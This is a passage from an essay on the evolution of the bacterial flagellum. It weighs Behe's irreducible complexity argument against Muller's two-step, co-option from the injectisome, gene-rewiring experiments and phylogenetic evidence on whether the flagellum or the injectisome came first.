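| E-ring protein | *S. meliloti* and *C. sphaeroides* | Flagella form but the cells can't swim |
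| E-ring protein | *B. burgdorferi* | Flagella form but the cells can't move |
| E-ring protein | *H. pylori* | Swimming is weaker |
| E-ring protein | *C. jejuni* | Swimming looks normal; the cells invade host cells poorly |
| E-ring protein | *E. coli* and *Salmonella* | Normal cells swim without it |

Flagellar motors differ even between the close relatives *H. pylori*, which lives in the stomach, and *C. jejuni*, which lives in the gut. *C. jejuni* has an E-ring with 17 spokes and a motor with 17 stator units. *H. pylori* has 13 spokes and 18 stator units, and its stator becomes unstable when the ring is missing. This mismatch may explain why *H. pylori* depends more on the ring, although nobody knows exactly what the ring does in either species.

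Laboratory tests can also understate how much a bacterium depends on a part. *C. jejuni* without FliO swims fairly well in a dish, but when Andrianova and colleagues fed it to newly hatched chicks, it reached only about an eighth of its normal numbers in their guts after a week. Selection acts on bacteria in guts, soil and seawater, so a part that seems optional in the laboratory may matter much more where the species lives.

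Critics of Behe should not overstate the importance of the missing parts. Dembski's definition requires only an irreducible core, and the flagellum seems to have one. The E-ring matters more because it is probably a real case of an extra part that later disappeared. Deleting genes from *E. coli* can't show which of its present parts an ancestor with an E-ring could have done without.

### How much every flagellum has in common

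Philip, Grewal and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the loss of flagellar motility across the tree of life*, searched 11,365 bacterial genomes for 54 proteins involved in building and running flagella. About 49 per cent of the genomes had at least 32 of the proteins, 47 per cent had 15 or fewer, and only 4 per cent fell in between. The team classed the first group as able to swim and the second as unable. This classification matched published observations for 86.5 per cent of the 1,937 species they checked.

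The gap in the middle is roughly what we would expect if most flagellar proteins are of little use to a modern bacterium without the rest. The proteins of the filament, hook, rod and rotor are gained and lost together across the family tree. Nearly every species classed as swimming has a filament protein. Swimming was lost about four times as often as it was gained, so bacteria with partial sets are mostly descendants of swimmers that have begun to lose their flagella. They are much better evidence of how flagella disappear than of how the first one arose.

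Even the core may vary somewhat. Four per cent of the species classed as swimming had a filament protein but not all three of the C-ring proteins FliG, FliM and FliN. Philip and colleagues ask how small a rotor can be and still work. Some of the missing proteins may be present but undetected, as with FliO. For example, earlier researchers reported that the heat-loving bacterium *Aquifex aeolicus* lacked FliM, but this survey found it.

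Such counts can also overstate how common or necessary a part is. The search found FliI, the export ATPase, in 99.6 per cent of all the genomes, including nearly all of those from bacteria that can't swim. Some of these matches are probably not flagellar proteins, because parts of the export apparatus have relatives with other functions. FliI's presence in nearly every genome also doesn't make it indispensable to the flagellum, as the *Salmonella* mutants without it show.

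### How an optional part becomes necessary

The American geneticist Hermann Muller explained in 1918 how a part can start out optional and become indispensable. He was trying to account for the large number of lethal mutations. He proposed that organisms acquire many characters that are at first "merely an asset", and that other characters then change in ways that depend on them. Losing one of the earlier characters is then fatal, although it would have done little harm before. In 1939 he used the same idea to explain why evolution seldom runs backwards. Theobald (2006), in *The Mullerian Two-Step*, quotes both passages and summarizes the argument as two steps: add a part, then make it necessary. Orr's objection to Behe, in which part A comes to depend on a helper B, is a later version of the same argument.

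Suppose part A moves a cell slowly, giving it a small advantage over cells that can't move. Part B makes A work better. A later mutation changes A into A′, which works even better with B but fails without it.

| Parts in the cell | Average number of offspring |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 |
| A alone | 1.02 |
| A and B | 1.03 |
| A′ and B | 1.04 |
| A′ alone | 1.00 |
| B alone | 1.00 |

Descendants of a cell with part A can acquire part B and then change A into A′, and selection favours both steps. Deleting either A′ or B then removes the whole advantage. Part A came first and B second, but A no longer exists, so a biologist who studied only the final system would find that it needs both A′ and B, and might conclude that neither could have come first.

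The same final system could also have arisen if A′ and B had appeared together by luck, with no working A before them. Deleting genes would give the same results in either case, so these experiments can't show whether the system arose through easy steps or improbable ones.

The second step does not have to be an improvement. If A′ and B together gave 1.03 offspring, the same as A and B, selection would neither favor nor oppose the change from A to A′, but A′ could still spread through the population by chance, and B would become necessary. This can happen repeatedly, because a mutation can create a new dependence just by damaging an ability that another part already provides. Undoing the dependence is harder, because if four other proteins have changed in ways that rely on B, all four must change back before a cell can lose B safely.

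Theobald illustrates the argument with a bridge of three stones in a row. Someone lays a long flat stone across the top and later removes the middle stone. People could cross the bridge at every stage, but now it will fail if any remaining stone is removed. As with the loss of Z in Draper's example, the route is direct and involves no co-option.

Muller overstated the consequences when he expected "very many, if not most" mutations to be lethal. The user swamidass notes in *The Mullerian Two-Step, or Why Behe's "Irreducible Complexity" is silly*, a forum post of the same passages, that most mutations are neutral. Cells are evidently less tightly interlocked than Muller supposed, but this doesn't affect his account of how particular parts come to depend on each other.

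### A proton pump that came to need a third protein

Muller could not watch a part become necessary. In 2012 Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues came close in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, by rebuilding ancient proteins and testing them in living yeast. They studied the V-ATPase, a machine that pumps protons into compartments inside the cells of animals, fungi and other complex organisms. Part of it is a ring of proteins that turns within a membrane as protons pass. In animals the ring contains two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. Fungi also have a third, Vma11, and yeast can't make a working pump without all three.

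Vma3 and Vma11 are so similar that they must have come from a single gene that was copied, perhaps around 800 million years ago or earlier. The team compared 139 related sequences from living species and calculated the most probable sequence of the protein that existed before the copying. They did the same for the ancient form of Vma16 and for the two descendants as they were soon after the copying. Then they made the genes and put them into yeast strains whose modern versions they had deleted. Yeast with a faulty pump can't grow in high concentrations of calcium, so the team tested whether the ancient proteins worked by checking whether the yeast grew in those conditions.

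The protein from before the gene duplication could replace either Vma3 or Vma11. Together with the ancient Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that lacked all three modern proteins. So a ring with two kinds of protein had been enough, and it was still enough in a modern cell. Of the two later proteins, one could replace only Vma3 and the other only Vma11.

To find out why, the researchers tested where each protein can sit in the ring. Vma16 appears once and has a neighbour on either side. They fused an ancient protein to one end or the other of Vma16, which fixed the ancient protein's position, and checked whether the pump still worked. The protein from before the gene was copied worked on either side. Each of its two descendants had lost the ability to make some of the contacts that hold the ring together. One now worked only on one side of Vma16 and the other only on the opposite side, so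 a complete ring required both.

Changing a single amino acid was enough to cause this. When the team made one such change to the old protein, it could no longer do the work of Vma3. A different change left it with only a little of its ability to do the work of Vma11. Both changes had occurred as the proteins evolved. The researchers found no sign that the three-protein ring did anything the older one could not. Their reconstructed sequences are estimates, but versions with other plausible amino acids at the uncertain positions also worked.

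It is harder to show that the extra protein brought no benefit at all. In *A ratchet for protein complexity* (2012), a commentary on the experiment, the biologist Ford Doolittle concedes that one can never rule out some subtle advantage, but he thinks neutrality is the most reasonable assumption. This matters little for Muller's argument, since the part became necessary either way.

The change also seems to happen easily. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* describes at least eight other lineages in which the same gene was copied independently and the copies appear to have diverged in a similar way. How often other machines have evolved this way is less certain. Finnigan and colleagues said they knew of no comparable analysis of another machine. Joseph Thornton, who led the work, said in the University of Chicago's *Scientists use ‘molecular time travel’ to recreate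 evolution of complexity* (2012) that he expected to see the same pattern in many of them. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in blood, has a partly different history. According to *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, its ancestors may have begun pairing up without any benefit, but the next step, from pairs to groups of four, immediately improved how the protein worked.

The experiment refutes the inference that a part that is indispensable now must always have been so. It turned a system with two indispensable proteins into one with three, and the third does a job that one of the others used to do. A defender of Behe can fairly reply that the pump worked before the change and already needed two kinds of protein. The experiment does not show how a ring that pumps protons came to exist.

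### The scaffolds of the *Campylobacter* motor

The flagellum has probably gone through something similar. *C. jejuni* has a much more elaborate motor than *E. coli*, with a framework of extra proteins. Feng, Tachiyama and colleagues (2025) mapped this framework in *The architecture, assembly, and evolution of a complex flagellar motor* by imaging the motors of mutants inside frozen cells. Seventeen spokes of the protein PflA radiate from the E-ring to a rim of PflB, which holds 17 stator units in place. A cage of 34 units, built from four more proteins, surrounds these parts.

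*C. jejuni* depends heavily on this framework. In normal cells, about 80 per cent of the motors have a full set of stator units. In mutants without PflA or PflB, the researchers saw no stator units, just as in a mutant without the stator protein MotA. Removing a stretch of only five amino acids near the end of PflB stopped the bacteria from swimming. Without the cage, only about a tenth of the motors had stator units. The cage also depends on the stator, because half of the cage fails to form when MotA is missing.

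*E. coli* swims well without spokes, a rim or a cage, so flagella don't need these parts in general, although the flagellum of *C. jejuni* does. The structure of its motor suggests why. The framework surrounds the stator units and separates them from the cell wall, so MotB can't anchor itself to the wall as it does in *E. coli*. A stator that was once anchored to the wall may have come to rely on the framework instead, much as A′ relies on B.

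The evidence for this history is stronger for some parts of the framework than for others. Feng and colleagues found the cage proteins only in the phylum that includes *Campylobacter*, so that phylum's common ancestor probably added the cage to a flagellum that already worked. The spokes may be much older. About half of all flagellated species have genes for PflA-like proteins near their flagellar genes, and the researchers think that the last bacterial common ancestor had spokes as well as an E-ring. If so, the lineage that led to the *E. coli* flagellum lost them, and its stator either became able to work without them or had never needed them. Nobody has rebuilt and tested the ancestral motors, as Finnigan and colleagues did with the proton pump, so the order in which parts became necessary is still inferred from living species.

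Three of the cage proteins are homologs of proteins in type IV pili, and parts of the other framework proteins resemble pilus proteins. Feng and colleagues conclude that an ancestor of this group recruited pilus components into its motor. Co-option seems to have supplied some of the parts, and later changes made the motor depend on them, as in Muller's route. The two processes combine easily because a recruited part can begin as a modest improvement and later become indispensable.

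### The first flagellum that worked

Muller's argument greatly reduces what the deletion experiments can prove. Suppose the first flagellum that could move a cell needed k parts, and a modern one needs n. Minnich's experiments measure n, but Behe's difficulty depends on k, because only the parts of the first working version had to come together before natural selection could favor them for swimming. Every later part could have been added as an improvement, or by chance, and become necessary afterwards. In the proton pump, the number of kinds of ring protein rose from two to three with no gain in function, and the *Campylobacter* cage shows that a flagellum can come to depend on new parts long after it first rotated.

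Muller's argument does not determine how large k was, and it can't reduce k to zero, since Theobald's two steps start from "a functioning precursor". Behe's reply to Orr, that swimming by paddling takes several parts from the outset, still applies here, so there was no simple A that swam feebly by itself before a helper was added. Comparing living bacteria doesn't determine k either. Their last common ancestor could probably already swim, so differences between living species mostly reflect changes to the flagellum after it first evolved.

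A large k would make the odds very long if the steps towards it were useless. Minnich himself mentioned the alternative in court, which is to assume "some selective advantage for an intermediate". That advantage can't have been swimming before the first flagellum turned, so it would have to be something else the parts did for the cell.

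## The co-option reply and what it has to show

Natural selection could have kept the parts of a flagellum before any flagellum could rotate if those parts already did another job for the cell. In the usual form of the co-option reply, that job was exporting proteins. The reply's best-known advocate is Kenneth Miller, the cell biologist who had cited the bones of the ear in arguing against Behe. His version later persuaded a federal court.

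### Miller's argument from the injectisome

Miller (2004) argues in *The Flagellum Unspun* that if natural selection can't build a flagellum because some thirty proteins must all be in place first, no smaller group of those proteins should do anything useful. The injectisome lacks most of the flagellum's parts, yet bacteria use it to cause dangerous diseases. Miller concludes that the flagellum isn't irreducibly complex.

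The injectisome undermines Behe's inference that selection had nothing to act on until the whole flagellum existed, but it doesn't show that the flagellum fails his definition of irreducible complexity. That definition concerns a single function, which for the flagellum is swimming, and an export apparatus by itself doesn't make a cell swim. Miller calls it self-contradictory to say that one irreducibly complex system contains another, but there is no contradiction if the two have different functions. A car can't run without its engine, for example, but the same engine could run a water pump.

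Miller also overstates the similarity between the two machines when he writes that the injectisome uses "a handful of proteins from the base of the flagellum". The injectisome uses homologs of those proteins, which have been evolving separately for a very long time, so removing parts from a flagellum would not produce an injectisome.

The same chapter attacks a calculation from Dembski's *No Free Lunch*. Dembski put the chance of getting one flagellar protein at random at 20⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹, which allows for the fact that many different amino acid sequences would work. For thirty proteins this gives

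(10⁻³⁹)³⁰ = 10⁻¹¹⁷⁰,

and Dembski treats anything less likely than 10⁻¹⁵⁰ as out of reach. Miller objects that nearly a third of these proteins have close relatives in a machine that works. On its own this hardly helps, since leaving ten proteins out of the product still gives 10⁻⁷⁸⁰. His other objection is much stronger. The figure is the chance that all the proteins form from random sequences with no help from selection, and no biologist thinks the flagellum arose that way.

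Miller has a better precedent in the Krebs cycle, a loop of chemical reactions with nine enzymes that is central to how cells use energy. Biologists had often cited it as hard to explain by natural selection, because a partial cycle seemed useless. In 1996 Enrique Meléndez-Hevia and colleagues found that nearly all of its proteins can serve other biochemical purposes, and worked out how the cycle could have formed from them. The flagellum does not yet have a comparable explanation. The injectisome suggests an earlier use for about a third of the flagellum's proteins, and Miller concedes that this doesn't explain how either machine evolved.

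### What the Dover court decided

Miller testified for the parents in *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, and Behe and Minnich testified for the school board. In December 2005 Judge John E. Jones III ruled against the board and found that intelligent design is not science. He largely accepted Miller's case on co-option. He wrote that losing a part may stop the flagellum from working as a rotary motor, but that Behe had excluded "by definition" a precursor with some other function, such as secretion. He described exaptation as a well-documented process and the injectisome as a possible precursor.

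Jones also stated that refuting irreducible complexity as an argument against evolution requires showing intermediate structures with selectable functions that could have evolved into the system in question. A plausible intermediate would meet this standard, so the court did not need to settle the true history. Minnich agreed on the stand that scientists were seriously investigating three possible histories: the injectisome came from the flagellum, the flagellum came from the injectisome, or both came from a common ancestor.

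The criticism of Behe's definition is fair to his statement that any precursor lacking a part is "by definition nonfunctional". It is less fair to his whole argument, which depends on how improbable indirect routes are, because showing that a precursor is possible doesn't show how probable those routes are. The ruling is also only as reliable as the evidence the two sides brought to court. It decided what a school board could do and added nothing to what biologists knew about flagella.

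### Three claims of different strength

People who cite the injectisome may be claiming any of three things, and they need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What secretion systems supply |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the parts can have another use | A working system, made from those parts or close relatives of them, that does something other than swim | All of it |
| An indirect route to the flagellum is possible | A series of useful stages from such a system to a swimming cell, with no step too improbable | One kind of stage |
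| Evolution took this route | Signs that an ancestor with the other use existed before the first flagellum | Little, because a living injectisome doesn't show what came before flagella |

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "possible" in the middle row. Behe already grants that such a route is possible in the sense that nobody has ruled it out. One useful stage isn't enough to show that bacteria could have followed the route in the time available, but it does improve the odds of any route that passes through it. The injectisome therefore weakens Behe's case without proving the opposite.

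Defenders of design often answer that the injectisome is younger than the flagellum. Its age matters a great deal to the claim about history, but it doesn't affect the claim that some of the parts can have another use. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, makes this point in its critique of *Explore Evolution*, a textbook that Minnich co-wrote. Even an injectisome that descended from a flagellum would show that a reduced set of parts can work and do something other than move a cell. Biologists who think the flagellum is older usually still think it began with secretion. *Loss of the Bacterial Flagellar Motor Switch Complex upon Cell Lysis* describes a common view, in which the flagellum began as a primordial secretion system, later gained its rod, hook and filament, and existed before the injectisome did.

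### Flagella that also secrete

The most direct evidence that the parts have another use is that every flagellum exports proteins to build its own outer parts. A participant in the forum thread *Brian Miller: Co-option and Irreducible Complexity* argues that this could easily have been the ancestral function of the export apparatus. If so, the apparatus only had to start exporting new proteins, without changing its function.

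Some flagella export proteins that aren't part of the flagellum. *Yersinia enterocolitica*, the gut pathogen that Minnich studied, releases an enzyme called YplA, which breaks down fats in membranes and contributes to disease. Glenn Young and colleagues showed in 1999 that the enzyme leaves the cell through the flagellar export apparatus.

*Campylobacter jejuni* has no injectisome, but it releases a set of proteins that help it invade host cells. In 2004 Michael Konkel and colleagues disabled its flagellar genes one at a time. Mutants with a damaged rod, hook or export apparatus didn't release these proteins. A mutant that lacked the main flagellin but kept a second, minor one couldn't swim but still secreted them, so an incomplete flagellum can be useful even when it doesn't work for swimming. A mutant with neither flagellin stopped secreting the proteins. The experiment therefore supports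 a second use for most of a flagellum, but it is weaker evidence about whether the export apparatus would be useful with nothing on top of it.

*Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of aphids, has lost its flagellin and its motor and can't swim, but its surface carries hundreds of flagellar bases with hooks. Researchers have proposed that these now export proteins to the host. The main evidence is that *Buchnera* has lost most of its ancestors' genes and would be unlikely to keep making such elaborate structures if they did nothing. That inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than observing the export directly. Snyder, Loman and colleagues, in *Bacterial flagellar diversity and evolution*, include these reduced flagella among the findings that have improved understanding of the subject, but warn against simple accounts of how the first flagella evolved.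 *Buchnera* descends from bacteria that swam, so its flagellar bases are remnants of a complete flagellum.

### The parts that the injectisome doesn't have

Dembski, Minnich and the philosopher Stephen Meyer, a leading advocate of intelligent design, all raised the same objection between 2003 and 2005. They argued that about ten flagellar proteins have relatives in the injectisome and the other thirty or so are unique to the flagellum. Co-option requires existing parts to reuse, and Minnich said in a video that the explanation ends up "borrowing parts from nothing". He repeated the claim about unique proteins in his expert report for the Dover trial.

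Mark Pallen and Nicholas Matzke checked the claim in a 2006 review, *From The Origin of Species to the origin of bacterial flagella*. They listed 42 flagellar proteins of *E. coli* and *Salmonella* and recorded which had known homologs, relying mostly on sequence comparisons. Matzke's *Flagellum evolution in Nature Reviews Microbiology* (2006), a blog post about the review, reproduces the list and adds up the results. Fifteen of the 42 proteins had no known homolog, and 23 seemed indispensable to modern flagella. Only FlgD, which caps the growing hook, and FliE, which joins the rod to the MS-ring, were in both groups.

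So Minnich's figure was badly wrong. But a protein's only homologs can be other flagellar proteins, and Matzke's totals don't distinguish such proteins from those with homologs outside the flagellum. Sorting the 23 indispensable proteins by their listed relatives separates the two groups.

| Known relatives in 2006 | Flagellar proteins | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins of the injectisome | FlhA, FlhB, FliF, FliI, FliK, FliM, FliN, FliP, FliQ, FliR | 10 |
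| Proteins of other systems in the cell | FliG, MotA, MotB | 3 |
| Only or mainly other flagellar proteins | FlgB, FlgC, FlgE, FlgF, FlgG, FlgK, FlgL, FliC | 8 |
| None | FlgD, FliE | 2 |

Three of these entries were tentative. Sequence comparison alone did not firmly establish that FliK and FliG have relatives outside the flagellum, or that FliC, the flagellin, is related to EspA, a filament protein found in some injectisomes. Snyder and colleagues later cited structural evidence that FliG is homologous to MgtE, a magnesium transporter.

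The co-option reply works rather well for the motor. The injectisome has no stator, but MotA and MotB have relatives in other protein complexes of the inner membrane, which are a possible source for the stator. The objection is stronger for the rod, hook and filament, where most of the known relatives are also flagellar proteins. *Update on PNAS flagellum paper* (2007) explains that these proteins fall into two families. One contains four rod proteins, the hook protein and the first junction protein, and the other contains the second junction protein and flagellin. If each family arose by gene duplication, the co-option reply has to account for two starting proteins instead of eight. Duplication doesn't explain what those two did before there was a flagellum.

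The Christian Apologetics Alliance (2013) makes a more careful version of the objection, naming six proteins with no known homologs in other systems: the rod cap, the proteins of the L- and P-rings, FliE, the filament cap and FlgM. All six are among Pallen and Matzke's fifteen. In 2006 one could answer that, of the six, only FliE was needed in every bacterial flagellum. Gram-positive bacteria, for example, have no outer membrane, and their flagella work without the L- and P-rings.

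That answer has become less secure. In *The last bacterial common ancestor encoded a complex flagellum*, Selcuk, Andrianova and colleagues (2026) searched a large set of bacterial genomes with more sensitive methods. They added 28 genes to the 24 flagellar genes that earlier work had found to be conserved across bacteria, which gives the last bacterial common ancestor a flagellum with 52 genes. Pallen and Matzke had also listed FliO as undetectable in some systems, but Andrianova and colleagues have since found it almost everywhere. Two is therefore probably too low a count of the parts that nearly every flagellum has and that have no known relatives.

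How much this helps Behe depends on how many of those parts were added after the first flagellum evolved. A search can also miss a relative that exists, just as it can miss FliO. *Structural modeling of the flagellum MS ring protein FliF* compared predicted shapes and found that FliF resembles part of the machinery some bacteria use to form spores, a link missing from the 2006 list.

### Whether recruited parts would fit together

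Even if every part did have a source, Behe's garage mousetrap analogy and McGowan's point about binding surfaces would still apply, because proteins that evolved for separate purposes would rarely fit one another.

Matzke answers, in his staged model of the flagellum's origin, that evolution recruited groups of parts that already fitted together. Each transition in the model needs one new binding site to join two existing subsystems, and selection then improves the match. Joining 23 separate proteins into one connected machine would have required at least 22 new contacts, whereas the model has only five events in which one subsystem joins another. This count doesn't establish whether those subsystems existed or whether each new combination was useful.

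Egelman (2009), in *Reducing irreducible complexity*, gives another reason to doubt that fit is such a severe obstacle. He suggests that protein assemblies can diverge quickly by changing their quaternary structure, the way their separate protein molecules pack together. If the same kinds of protein can form new arrangements fairly easily, the close fit in a modern flagellum is weaker evidence that the first version was hard to evolve. Egelman is suggesting a mechanism, which doesn't establish how often a new arrangement would be useful.

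The most detailed attempt to quantify the difficulty is *Advances in biology discredit argument that cooption can explain irreducible complexity*. Its author, Brian Miller, is a physicist at the Discovery Institute, the main organisation promoting intelligent design, and is on the opposite side of the debate from Kenneth Miller. Brian Miller treats adding the filament as a single step. He argues that this step requires flagellin, the filament cap and both junction proteins at once, because the filament can't assemble properly without all four. Each protein has between 317 and 547 amino acids.

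Brian Miller applies a mathematical model from researchers at Harvard and IST Austria. In this model, a gene changes at random until it hits one of a set of target sequences, and the expected waiting time grows exponentially with the gene's length. Starting only a few steps from a target doesn't help, because most mutations lead away from it. Miller infers that an existing protein would take as long to become a flagellar protein as a random sequence would, and that proteins much longer than 250 amino acids had almost no chance of arising.

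In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues also showed that the search becomes feasible if something keeps producing fresh starting sequences near the target. Gene duplication can do this. The original gene stays in place because the cell needs it, so when one copy mutates away from the target, another can start from the same point. Brian Miller describes their results about long waiting times but omits this one, although it concerns the process he is discussing. Three of his four proteins also belong to the two families of related flagellar proteins, which suggests that they arose by duplication.

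His argument is stronger when he says that a protein must not only exist but also be useful when it arrives. Making large amounts of flagellin that never form a filament would be a serious waste. But his calculation assumes that the first filament needed the same four proteins as a modern one, and nobody knows what the first filament needed.

### Whether the cell could coordinate the assembly

The remaining objection is that a cell with a full set of matching parts must also make them in the right amounts and at the right time, and put them in the right places. Brian Miller argues that proteins made at the wrong moment would either fail to enter the export gate or enter it and obstruct other parts. According to a technical paper quoted in *Intelligent Design and the Genetics of the Bacterial Flagellum* (2005), separate control of the two export systems may be critical in bacteria with both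 a flagellum and an injectisome, because the systems are so closely related. This second problem would have arisen for the first flagellum only if its bacterium already had a similar exporter with a different job.

Dembski accounted for coordination by multiplying the chance of getting the proteins by the chance that they end up in the same region of the cell and the chance that they assemble correctly. Kenneth Miller replies that this counts the same thing more than once. Bacterial proteins generally carry the signals for their location and assembly in their own amino acid sequences, so a cell with the right sequences also has most of the assembly instructions. The way a flagellum grows supports him up to a point. The hook forms after the rod partly because it grows on the rod.

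Sequence is not the only control, because cells also switch flagellar genes on and off. Matzke calls regulation the design movement's most common fallback argument. He replies that, according to the 2006 list, no dedicated regulator occurs in all flagella, except possibly FliK, the ruler protein, which has a counterpart in the injectisome. *Caulobacter*, for instance, seemed to have neither FlgM nor the protein that FlgM inhibits. Selcuk and colleagues weaken this reply too, since in their account the ancestral flagellum already had regulatory checkpoints. The first flagellum may still have managed with cruder controls, but the distribution of regulators in living species is no longer good evidence for that.

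*Evolutionary rewiring of bacterial regulatory networks* (Taylor, Mulley and colleagues, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment that directly tested part of this objection. The researchers removed FleQ, the protein that acts as the master switch for the flagellar genes, from the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The bacteria also couldn't make the slippery substance that lets them slide over a surface. The researchers put them on soft agar, where the cells used up the food around them and began to starve. Any cell that could move would reach more food.

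Within 96 hours the bacteria had flagella again. Taylor and Mulley, in *Evolutionary resurrection of flagellar motility via rewiring of the nitrogen regulation system*, report that this happened consistently, and by the same two steps:

1. A mutation in one of three genes that control the cell's use of nitrogen increased the amount of active NtrC. This protein normally turns on genes for taking up nitrogen, but it is a distant homolog of FleQ, and in excess it began to turn on flagellar genes too. The cells spread slowly.
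2. A mutation in the gene for NtrC itself then shifted the protein's activity from the nitrogen genes towards the flagellar ones. The flagellar genes returned to their normal level of activity, and the cells spread quickly.

The researchers found seven different versions of the second mutation, one of which arose independently in four populations. The University of Reading's *Weekend evolution* (2015) reports that after the first mutation, the mutants could move but couldn't regulate nitrogen properly, and it could build up to toxic levels. Starvation probably made this tolerable, since little nitrogen was available.

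Starvation may also explain why the bacteria recruited NtrC, even though several other regulators in the same family resemble FleQ more closely. A starving cell already has its nitrogen system switched on. *Evolutionary innovation through transcription factor rewiring in microbes* reports a follow-up experiment in which bacteria that also lacked NtrC could still recover their motility by recruiting a different member of this family of 22 regulators.

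This is an observed case of co-option, and it proceeded much as Draper had imagined. The recruited protein did its new job badly at first but still gave the cell an advantage, and a later mutation improved it. The two mutations didn't have to occur together, because the slow spreaders had already multiplied by the time the second one appeared. The result counts against the argument that control of the flagellum is too intricate to change by small steps.

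The bacteria could regain their flagella in a weekend because the genes for the rod, hook, filament, motor and export apparatus were intact throughout, and the cells had lost only the means of turning them on. NtrC was also well suited to replace FleQ, since both activate genes through the same partner protein. Building a flagellum for the first time would have required new structural proteins and new contacts between them, and the mutations produced neither.

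## Which came first, the flagellum or the injectisome

Three hypotheses would explain why the flagellum and the injectisome have so many homologous proteins. In the flagellum-first hypothesis, a flagellum lost its swimming parts and the rest became the injectisome. In the injectisome-first hypothesis, an injectisome gained a rod, hook, filament and motor. In the common-exporter hypothesis, both machines evolved independently from an older protein exporter.

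The injectisome has fewer parts than the flagellum, but this doesn't show that it came first, because machines can lose parts as well as gain them, as *Buchnera* shows. Its function suggests that it came later, because it acts on the cells of eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Cavalier-Smith (2006), in *Rooting the tree of life by transition analyses*, notes that fossil evidence indicates bacteria are much older than eukaryotes, so the earliest bacteria had no such cells to inject. They could still have had a simpler exporter with another use. For further evidence, biologists have compared the proteins themselves.

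### Finding the root of a tree

Researchers build a protein's family tree by lining up its sequences from many species and looking for the branching pattern that best explains the differences. The resulting tree is unrooted, which means that it groups similar sequences but doesn't show the direction of evolution along its branches. The sequences don't reveal that direction because, as Cavalier-Smith explains, any letter of DNA can replace any other and later change back.

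Suppose an unrooted tree contains two flagellar sequences, F1 and F2, and two injectisome sequences, N1 and N2, with a middle branch joining the F pair to the N pair. An unrooted tree of n sequences has 2n − 3 branches, so this one has five. The root, the common ancestor of all four sequences, could lie on any of them.

| Position of the root | Resulting family tree | Hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|---|
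| On the branch to F1 or F2 | Injectisomes are an offshoot of flagella | Flagellum first |
| On the branch to N1 or N2 | Flagella are an offshoot of injectisomes | Injectisome first |
| On the middle branch | The two groups separated at the start | None decisively |

Even if the root lies on the middle branch, which people often take as support for the common-exporter hypothesis, the ancestor there could have been a flagellum. One line of its descendants would have had to lose the ability to swim before the lineages of today's flagella diverged.

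Researchers find the root by adding an outgroup, a related sequence that branched off before the others began to diverge. A lizard sequence can serve as the outgroup for a tree of mammals. The root is the point where the outgroup joins the tree.

An outgroup for these two machines must be a protein that resembles one of their shared parts but belongs to neither machine, and such proteins are scarce. Medini, Covacci and Donati (2006), in *Protein Homology Network Families Reveal Step-Wise Diversification*, sorted 761,260 proteins from 251 genomes into families. The families of SctJ and the five export apparatus proteins contained only proteins from flagella and injectisomes. The ATPase, by contrast, fell into a family of 973 proteins that includes ATP synthases, the enzymes that make much of a cell's ATP.

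### One split, two readings

The early studies disagreed, although they described much the same pattern. In *Phylogenetic analyses of the constituents of Type III protein secretion systems*, Nguyen, Paulsen and colleagues (2000) built trees for the components sequenced by then. The flagellar proteins clustered apart from their injectisome counterparts, which suggested that the two systems had diverged after a very early duplication of a gene cluster. The trees of flagellar proteins mostly matched the family tree of the bacteria that carried them, as expected if flagella had passed from parent to offspring. Injectisome genes seemed to have jumped between species, always as a complete set. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the flagellum was the precursor.

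Gophna, Ron and Graur (2003), in *Bacterial type III secretion systems are ancient*, used evolutionary trees of four conserved proteins to reach the opposite conclusion. They concluded that the two systems share an ancestor but evolved independently, and that this "effectively refuted" the idea that injectisome genes came from flagellar ones. They also inferred that bacteria had been passing injectisome genes to other species for longer, and more often, than previously thought.

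A clean split between the two groups can't support such a strong conclusion. It would be evidence against the idea that the injectisome branched off from a living lineage of flagella, but not against the idea that it came from an earlier flagellum. Abby and Rocha later pointed out that the single split in studies from this period fits all three hypotheses.

The question stayed open for some years. Milton Saier, the corresponding author of the 2000 study, returned to the subject in *Evolution of bacterial type III protein secretion systems* (2004). In his 2003 model, Matzke had assumed that the injectisome came from the flagellum, partly to show that the case for evolution was strong even if it did. By September 2006 he leaned somewhat towards treating the two as sister groups, and said scientists were split.

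### Abby and Rocha's rooted tree

In 2012 Abby and Rocha had far more genomes to work with. They searched 1,385 of them for 12 families of genes: eight found in both machines, the secretin that forms the injectisome's outer-membrane channel, and three found only in flagella. They identified 699 flagella and 222 non-flagellar systems. The flagella came from 14 major groups of bacteria, including two whose members have no outer membrane. The non-flagellar systems came from only three: Proteobacteria, Chlamydiae and Verrucomicrobia.

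They rooted the tree with the ATPase, the only shared protein with outside relatives similar enough to use. Their outgroup was the matching part of the ATP synthase and of the V-ATPase, the proton pump that Finnigan and colleagues studied in yeast. *Insight Into Distinct Functional Roles of the Flagellar ATPase Complex* describes the export ATPase complex as structurally similar to the cytoplasmic part of the ATP synthase, which also supports this choice.

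The aligned proteins averaged 459 amino acids, and Abby and Rocha kept the 296 most informative positions. They ran 200 tree searches and chose the tree that made the observed sequences most probable. Its root lies among the flagellar sequences, and all the injectisomes form a single branch within the flagellar part of the tree.

They then tested this result with a method called bootstrapping. They made 1,000 artificial alignments, each by drawing 296 columns at random from the real one and putting every column back before the next draw. Some columns therefore appear several times in an artificial alignment, while others are missing. The chance that a given column is missing is

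(1 − 1/296)²⁹⁶ ≈ 0.37.

Each artificial alignment yields its own tree. A result that depends on only a few unusual columns will be missing from many of these trees. The flagellum-first result appeared in 84 per cent of them, and the other two hypotheses shared the rest. In a second analysis with more sequences, it appeared in just over 72 per cent.

### How far to trust the root

A bootstrap score measures how consistently the columns of an alignment support one result. An error that affects the whole alignment will also turn up in the artificial alignments made from it, so a score of 84 per cent doesn't mean that the hypothesis has an 84 per cent chance of being true.

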